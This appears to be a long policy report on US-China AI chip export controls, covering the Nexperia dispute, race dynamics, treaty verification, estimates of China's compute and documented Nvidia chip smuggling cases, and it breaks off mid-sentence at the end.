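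The bill is better for South Korea than for the Netherlands. It exempts existing fabs in China from the new countrywide controls as long as a company from outside China and the other listed countries still owns and runs them. The exemption protects the Samsung and SK Hynix plants but not ASML's sales to SMIC.

The bill also partly answers the complaint about double standards, because it would bar exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. But American companies could still sell China weaker AI chips, under the same 50% limit as now, while ASML could not sell it even an old immersion machine. CNAS's answer is that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a machine keeps making new ones. It still concludes that Washington should tighten its chip controls if it wants the allies' support.

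### Nexperia

The Netherlands was quickly caught between the two powers in 2025. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. It belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. When BIS extended the list to affiliates on 29 September 2025, Nexperia came under the same restrictions.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself the power to block decisions at Nexperia. He said the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was mismanaging it and that Europe could lose the company's technology and production. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang in early October. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but court papers showed that in June American officials had told Dutch diplomats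 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to get an exemption from the list.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Most of Nexperia's chips, including those it fabricates in Europe, go to a plant in Dongguan for packaging, so carmakers soon ran short. Honda cut production in North America. At the end of October, Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, under which Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year and Beijing began allowing Nexperia's exports again. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

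That did not end the split within the company. Its Dutch head office had stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese unit had stopped taking instructions from the head office. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended. Washington had by then withdrawn the rule that helped start the dispute, but the Dutch still had a divided company and an angry trading partner. They would understandably hesitate to adopt stricter American rules on ASML, which matters far more to them.

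### Is the race the greater danger?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, objects to the reason for the controls more than to their details. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to win a race to superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could create one. If each government believes the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, it has a reason to accept dangerous shortcuts, and cooperation starts to look naive.

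The evidence on China's intentions is mixed. Its government puts much of its effort into spreading AI through the economy, as in its current five-year plan. But the founder of DeepSeek has said his goal is AI that matches humans in every area, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. The Chinese government could also change its priorities before outsiders noticed.

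A simple model shows what is at stake in this disagreement. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined teams racing to build powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins, and each precaution slows it down. The teams also have some degree of "enmity". At 0, a team doesn't mind if its rival wins safely, and at 1 it considers that as bad as a catastrophe. If there are two teams and both know who is ahead, then

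leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

In a model of the race, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. A leader who took more care would give the other team a reason to cut corners and overtake. If the lead is 0.2, meaning the leader could raise its safety by 0.2 before losing its advantage, and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If export controls double the lead to 0.4, safety rises to 0.8. But if they also double enmity to 1, safety stays at 0.4.

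Amodei's argument for buying time is about the lead, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's is mostly about enmity. The model can't be used to estimate how much a chip ban changes the lead or the enmity, and it leaves out the rivalry between American companies.

### Taiwan

Another argument for narrower controls is that the current ones leave China with less to lose from a war over Taiwan. When Chinese companies depended on TSMC's fabs there, a war would have cut China off from its best chips. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until 2020. Now China can't get the most advanced chips made there, but American AI companies would lose most of their supply if the fabs were destroyed. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made this argument in 2025 and suggested selling China chips made in Taiwan, to keep it dependent on them, while tightening controls on the tools it needs to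 make its own.

The main reply is that losing access to chips would be a small part of the harm a war would do to China, which would also face sanctions, a collapse in trade and possibly defeat by the United States. The Communist Party's claim to Taiwan is also much older than TSMC. The controls haven't ended China's dependence on TSMC either, since Chinese customers still accounted for about a tenth of its revenue in 2025, mostly from chips that the controls allow. Supporters of denial add that selling China more AI chips could strengthen its armed forces, which might make an invasion more likely to succeed.

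These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. The war would be so destructive that even a small change in its cost would matter. But Thompson's remedy needs Beijing's consent, and Beijing is now holding back the H200s, which TSMC makes. China's leaders seem to want to depend less on Taiwanese chips, whatever Washington allows.

### What a deal would have to verify

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that neither country could win an AI arms race and that the two should cooperate on safety. Export controls could be part of a bargain. For example, the United States might license more chips if both countries agreed to limit the size of training runs and let each other verify compliance.

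The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has proposed a ceiling on training. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the usual rule of thumb, so the treaty would have banned it. The cluster limit is low because small clusters are hard to find. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to reach the training limit.

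Inspectors would first have to know how many chips each country has and where they are. Few fabs can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips at the factory and check their locations later to see if any had moved. Older chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100s was smuggled into China through 2025, enough for almost 300 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3.

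Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on, and the developer keeps a record of its training runs. Inspectors pick chips at random and repeat short stretches of the recorded training to see if the fingerprints match. They don't need to check many chips, because if 5% are working on a secret model, a random sample of 100 will miss all of them only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). But the method works only for declared chips, and only if nobody has tampered with the part that saves the fingerprints.

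Objectors say China would cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not steal commercial secrets by hacking, and within three years American officials were accusing it of breaking the promise. Neither agreement provided for inspections, but the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles did, and American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory for 13 years. That is a more encouraging precedent for counting chips at a fab, although in 2014, 13 years after the inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty.

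China has its own reasons for distrust. Inspectors in a data centre could steal model weights or choose targets for sabotage. After the reversals over the H20, China may also doubt that the United States would keep its side of a bargain. A trade of chips for limits is also lopsided, because the United States could not take back the chips it had delivered if China abandoned the limits. Delivering the chips in small batches, each after a successful inspection, would reduce that risk.

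### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two governments have so far agreed on much less. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

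The two governments did not settle on a shared term. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese State Council still called the talks the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' announcements.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American remote-access rule took effect. They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific result in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military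 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

An incident channel needs little trust, since either side can see whether the other answers. A promise about military decisions is harder to check than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count the chips in a building but would struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or simply approved what the software recommended.

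## How much computing power China has, and where it comes from

China probably had AI chips equivalent to about 2 million Nvidia H100s on its territory at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies rented the equivalent of roughly another million abroad. Together, these made up about a seventh of the world's AI compute. Published estimates of China's share range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things.

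### Counting the chips

The fullest breakdown comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles from 2026. In the first, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled or rented. He estimated a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with 90% confidence that the true figure was between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | Method |
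|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia and AMD sales |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and estimates of Huawei's output |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation from reported cases |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation from known data centres |

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their revenue. Almost half of the legally imported compute comes from about 1.5 million H20s. These equal 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million in memory speed, so China can probably run finished models on a larger scale than its total in H100 equivalents suggests.

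Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, is a distant second with about 8%.

Other estimates of the smuggled chips are higher. Epoch AI's central figure is 660,000 H100e. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), a newsletter from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, that is more than a million H100e.

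The rented chips are the hardest to count. Zakaria gave each known or suspected data centre a range of possible sizes and added a multiplier for those nobody has found. A computer then drew values from these ranges many times. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle.

Zakaria thought network delays would probably keep Chinese companies from training large models on rented chips. This is doubtful, because training needs fast links between the chips, not between the chips and the engineers. A reader of the article suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

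### Counting the work

ChinaTalk's second estimate starts from the work that Chinese AI does. Its author, Nick Corvino, did not see Zakaria's total until he had finished his own. He calculated it in four steps:

1. China's chatbots, business software, recommender systems, surveillance and other AI services keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so these services need about 431,000 H100e.
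3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training cluster runs for four months a year at 80% of capacity, each chip provides about 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. That makes about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumed that only 20% of China's chips are doing anything at a given moment, since many are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

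The match with Zakaria's total is less impressive than it looks, because the 20% is a rough judgement based on conversations and other people's estimates. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. Corvino also seems to count idle chips twice, because his 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. By his own figures, only about 271,000 H100e are in use at an average moment. If that is 20% of the total, China has about 1.4 million.

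An official Chinese figure is a better check on the number of chips inside the country. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. Chinese officials usually count 16-bit operations, and if they did so here, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s. Zakaria's total without the rented chips is 1.8 million, and Epoch AI's smuggling study implies about 2 million. The official figure may be lower because it leaves out some smuggled chips.

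### Why Epoch AI reports both 5% and 10%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate covered only chips that customers in mainland China had bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and excluded smuggled ones. By this measure, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of compute.

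The 10% comes from a dataset that Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI used customs and domestic production data to estimate which countries the chips had ended up in since 2022, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs records can reveal chips that never appear in a seller's figures for China. For example, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

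Smuggled chips could explain most of the difference between the two shares. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power, 660,000 H100 equivalents, is about 3% of a world total of roughly 20 million. Chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei add about 1%, by ChinaTalk's count. The two datasets also cover different periods, so the shares would not match exactly even if they included the same chips. Neither includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would add about another 5%.

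China has a larger share of the world's AI chips than of the world's AI computing power because many of its chips are weaker models. In Taiwan, 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China had about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power.

These figures go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would bring the compute inside China to almost 3 million H100e, not counting other Chinese chips or newly smuggled ones. But if the world total grows 2.6-fold that year, to about 50 million H100e, China's share would fall from about 10% to perhaps 6 or 7%, even though it would have much more compute.

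### Why Huawei can't make more chips

Huawei's customers want more AI chips than it can make. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company had put off selling the chips abroad. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), DeepSeek alone wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for one data centre. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

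Part of the problem is that many of SMIC's dies don't work. Epoch AI gives an example that assumes 70% of the dies for a Huawei phone chip work, at 137 square millimetres each. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. By the same formula, about 18% of the Ascend 910C's dies would work, and about 35% of the Ascend 950's smaller ones.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei avoided some of this trouble in 2024, before BIS's foundry rule, by getting about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

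The shortage of HBM is worse. In the last months of 2024, before the American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. It forecasts Huawei's output for the year by adding up the chips that each supply of memory allows:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with a slower type of memory
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled foreign HBM
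- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

That makes 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents expected from Nvidia. Only about one chip in six has Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while a third have foreign HBM. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual rises in two distributors' revenue and calls the estimate highly speculative.

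Epoch AI calculated how much computing power Huawei could produce in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. It assumed that CXMT would increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumed that Huawei would get about two-thirds of this, and that a smaller company, XMC, would add a tenth as much as CXMT makes. Huawei would make about 1 million H100e a year, or about 1% of the nearly 100 million that Nvidia would make.

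The 4% and 1% figures for Huawei's share aren't directly comparable, because the 4% includes chips with foreign HBM or slower memory and the 1% excludes both. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make only about 0.5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, so its share would double by 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73-fold to 11-fold over those years, but its chips are also improving faster. They have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026 and would have nine times as much in 2028.

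If CXMT meets its targets, Huawei will probably make more than 1% of Nvidia's output, because it can still smuggle HBM or use slower memory. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028. If Chinese memory production grows very fast, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

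### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Sales estimates don't show whether chips are installed and running. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the compute at one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. AI servers produce so much heat that the cooling equipment on a building's roof gives a rough idea of how much power they use.

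Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three seemed to be operating, since the images showed signs of moving fans. The researchers used Huawei's sales from a few months before each building opened to work out which chips it could have installed. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100e, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 104,000 H100e once the fourth building opens in late December 2026, and 141,000 in early 2028.

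The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 910B and 910C chips with the combined computing power of about 890,000 Nvidia H100s. The chips outside Horinger would fill ten more sites of the same size. Because so few sites that large have been found, most of Huawei's chips are probably either not yet installed or in smaller data centres, which are less useful for training large models.

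### How many H200s have arrived

About 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by 11 November 2026, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). They added about 2% to the compute China had at the start of the year. Both sides of the American debate had expected far more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

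The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong could quickly change this. Together they have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### How much rented compute the November rule could remove

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute. By ChinaTalk's figures, the share is 52%, most of it rented. A single foreign company can supply a lot of this rented compute. Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

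The BIS rule of November 2026 requires a licence for rentals of more than about 760 H100s, so it should cover nearly all the large clusters in ChinaTalk's count. It exempts recommender systems, which use about 13% of China's inference compute by Corvino's estimate. If these systems use the same share of the rented chips, rentals of about 900,000 H100-equivalents would need a licence.

If BIS refused every licence, Chinese companies would lose those 900,000 H100e, or almost a third of ChinaTalk's total for China. If it licensed half of the compute, they would lose 450,000. But ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute ranges from 500,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and refusing every licence could remove any amount in that range. Beijing could replace two-thirds of the 900,000 by letting in the H200s from Hong Kong, though many of the rented chips are newer and better.

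Some suppliers are acting before BIS decides. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) said on 4 December that Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have paused loans for related projects, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Chinese companies could therefore lose more compute than the rule itself requires. But they can still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from China, and an export control does not obviously apply to chips that stay in the United States.

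### What data would settle the total

The most useful data would show who rents chips in foreign data centres. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but the rule has not taken effect. Licence applications under the November rule may give BIS some of the same information.

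Better production figures would improve estimates of the chips inside China. Most chip designers don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue. Several Chinese designers plan to sell shares to the public, and their prospectuses could reveal more. For Huawei, the most useful figures would be CXMT's HBM output and the share of it that works.

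Customs data could narrow the range of estimates for smuggled chips if researchers could match individual shipments. Chinese and Taiwanese totals differ even without smuggling, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. Satellite studies of more Chinese data centres would provide a separate check, because smuggled chips need power and cooling to run, as legally bought ones do.

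## How chips are smuggled to China, and how many

Smugglers had probably moved the equivalent of several hundred thousand Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000, about a third of the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody can count these chips directly, so researchers start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found and guess how many went undetected.

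### How the trade works

Most of the known cases follow a similar pattern. A Chinese buyer who can't get a licensed chip pays a front company outside China to order servers. The front company tells the manufacturer that the servers are for its own use or for a permitted customer. The servers go to a third country, often in Southeast Asia, and then on to China under false papers.

Some fronts are shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Others are real cloud providers, which order large numbers of chips directly from chip or server makers and send some to China. Cloud providers are probably harder to catch, because a visiting inspector will find a data centre with working servers.

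Inside China, where selling the chips is legal, dealers advertise them openly. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI puts resale prices at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The smallest case it lists involved a college student with six chips. In one of the larger cases, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so big that Nvidia's staff had to visit the site to check that the equipment was properly installed.

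Buyers pay these prices because the Chinese alternatives are worse and scarcer. CNAS looked at 22 notable Chinese AI models built by early 2025 whose training hardware was publicly known, and found that only two were trained on Chinese chips.

### The Super Micro case

The largest case involves employees of Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged co-founder Wally Liaw, sales manager Steven Chang and outside broker Willy Sun, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the men sold about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a pass-through company that was secretly buying for customers in China, and that they showed inspectors dummy servers after the real ones had left.

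The $2.5 billion is the value of what the pass-through company bought, and prosecutors have not traced all of it to China. Epoch AI notes that the March indictment contains an explicit claim of shipment to China for only $510 million of servers, sent in April and May 2025. For the rest, prosecutors argue that the company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China.

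On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, the Chinese businessman Sam Shao, to the case. They allege that he paid for servers for the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who was buying. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). That doesn't prove the company received any chips, but prosecutors also say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military.

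Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives more detail from the new indictment. In late February 2025 the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed, which should have ended sales to it. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order 256 more servers quickly.

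Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says that it is cooperating with the investigation and that the men broke its policies. Sun's plea is good evidence of a conspiracy, but no jury has yet heard the evidence on how many servers reached China.

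### Megaspeed's missing chips

Journalists had suspected Megaspeed for more than a year before prosecutors named it. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Nvidia had listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes for AI), though Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000. The roughly 50,000 missing GPUs could be in China, but some may have been in storage or in transit, or Megaspeed may have sold them to someone else.

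Nvidia says it has found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips to China.

The December charges appear to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part, and the Attorney General said he had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is holding an internal inquiry.

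### California, Texas and Singapore

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that Lui, who has not been convicted, used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) said the buyer was the Chinese government.

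The best-established figure comes from an earlier and smaller case, Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors in Texas announced in December 2025. Hao Global, a company near Houston, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty that October. Prosecutors said the company and Hsu had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. According to Epoch AI, the plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. At $25,000 each, a typical price in Epoch AI's other cases, those chips would be worth about $44 million. So even when defendants plead guilty, the number of chips that reached China may be much smaller than the prosecutors' dollar figure implies.

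Singapore has brought a case against three men arrested in early 2025 on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, which Epoch AI counts as about 15,600 H100s.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI built its April 2026 estimate in two ways and then combined them. One method begins with the chips that smugglers allegedly diverted from lawful supply chains. A simplified version, which uses the middle of each of Epoch AI's ranges, goes like this:

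1. The public allegations from 2024 and 2025 add up to 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of these. Epoch AI assumes that it involved 80,000 chips and that half were Blackwell B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Megaspeed's missing chips, mostly B200s, account for another 111,000, and all the other cases together for about 30,000.
2. Not all of these chips necessarily reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers did, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoints leaves about 191,000.
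3. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated. If they are 80% accurate overall, 153,000 remain.
4. Investigators and journalists find only some of the smuggling. If they find a quarter of it, the total is four times as large, or about 612,000.

Epoch AI simulated random draws from the full ranges, so its result differs a little. Its median for this method is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

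The last step matters most. Here is how the simplified total changes with the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10–80% for the detection rate, but a note gives 10–60%. The evidence for the middle figure is thin and comes partly from other crimes. Investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips are more likely to be detected than smuggled drugs because an investigator who catches a repeat smuggler can use the financial records to find earlier shipments.

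A 25% detection rate means that three-quarters of the smuggling is still unknown. In the simplified version, that is about 459,000 H100e, or more than four times what probably reached China through the Super Micro scheme. At a 10% detection rate, the unknown portion would be about 13 times the Super Micro amount. It seems unlikely that 13 schemes of that size have escaped notice, since large orders attract attention from manufacturers, banks and competitors. But many small dealers, who are harder to find, could together smuggle a large amount. The government may also know of cases it hasn't made public. In the Super Micro case, BIS put a hold on shipments to the pass-through company long before prosecutors charged anyone.

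### Counting the dealers instead

Epoch AI's other method uses sales inside China. Smuggled chips usually reach users through dealers, so multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells should give roughly the same total. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers, based mostly on the newspaper investigations, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips, both near the geometric means of those ranges, the total would be 120,000. A few very large dealers could raise it a lot.

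The range for 2025 is wider because fewer journalists counted dealers that year. But the Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of banned chips between April and July, while the H20 was off the market. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for about $400 million. Epoch AI allowed for dealers of that size, then raised its total to include chips that companies smuggle without a dealer, since it thinks dealers handle about 82% of the trade. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

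The two medians are fairly close, which is reassuring, but the methods are not fully independent. Some of the same brokers appear in both, and both depend on what a few newspapers found.

Epoch AI got its median of 660,000 and its range of 290,000 to 1.6 million by averaging random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the first. The lower limit is higher than that of either method alone because the average is very low only when both draws are low. If the methods share the same errors, this makes the range too narrow. A total of 200,000 is therefore less unlikely than the range suggests.

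At the prices in the Super Micro case, the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's central estimate would cost about $12 billion, and even 290,000 would cost about $5 billion. If the central estimate is right, smugglers moved more in two years than the $10 billion worth of chips that Amodei thought they would struggle to hide, although some of the smuggling was discovered.

### Did Epoch AI count some chips twice?

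In April, Epoch AI treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate, noting that Megaspeed and the pass-through company appeared to be different businesses and that Megaspeed reportedly bought its servers from another manufacturer, Aivres, and from Nvidia directly. The December indictment makes this less certain, since prosecutors now say that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed. The two cases make up 89% of the 282,000 H100e, so counting the same servers in both could noticeably inflate the total.

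The overlap between the two counts is probably small. Bloomberg's figure of 136,000 is for GPUs that Megaspeed itself imported. If Liaw and Shao hid Megaspeed's orders behind a Japanese company and sent the servers to China, those servers probably never appeared among Megaspeed's imports, so their GPUs wouldn't be among the 50,000 missing from its data centres.

But if all 1,000 servers from the Japanese order are in both counts, the overlap would be 8,000 chips, because AI servers usually hold eight GPUs. That would be about 20,000 H100e if the chips were B200s. Removing them from the Megaspeed figure would lower the simplified total from 612,000 to about 580,000. In the worst case, where every missing Megaspeed chip was also in the Super Micro count, the total would fall to about 434,000. The estimate from dealers would not change, so Epoch AI's combined figure would fall by less.

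The indictment also gives a reason to raise the estimate. Epoch AI assumed that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips had gone to China, because the evidence was a newspaper report. Prosecutors now allege that Megaspeed was smuggling servers there. If this raises the best guess from half of the missing chips to three-quarters, the simplified total rises by about 90,000, which is more than removing the 1,000 servers would subtract. If the Japanese order was not part of the original $2.5 billion, Epoch AI didn't count those servers at all.

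The charges against Lui, by contrast, are not a reason to raise the total, because Epoch AI's estimate already allows for undetected cases and his may be one of them.

### What other estimates show

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, but said the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated the two kinds of front company separately, using reported order sizes where it could find them.

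As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. These figures implied a total of about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate their stock, and several may be advertising the same chips. But the count leaves out chips that buyers have already installed.

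ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e through 2025 used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added a projection for 2025. Epoch AI compared the central estimates year by year:

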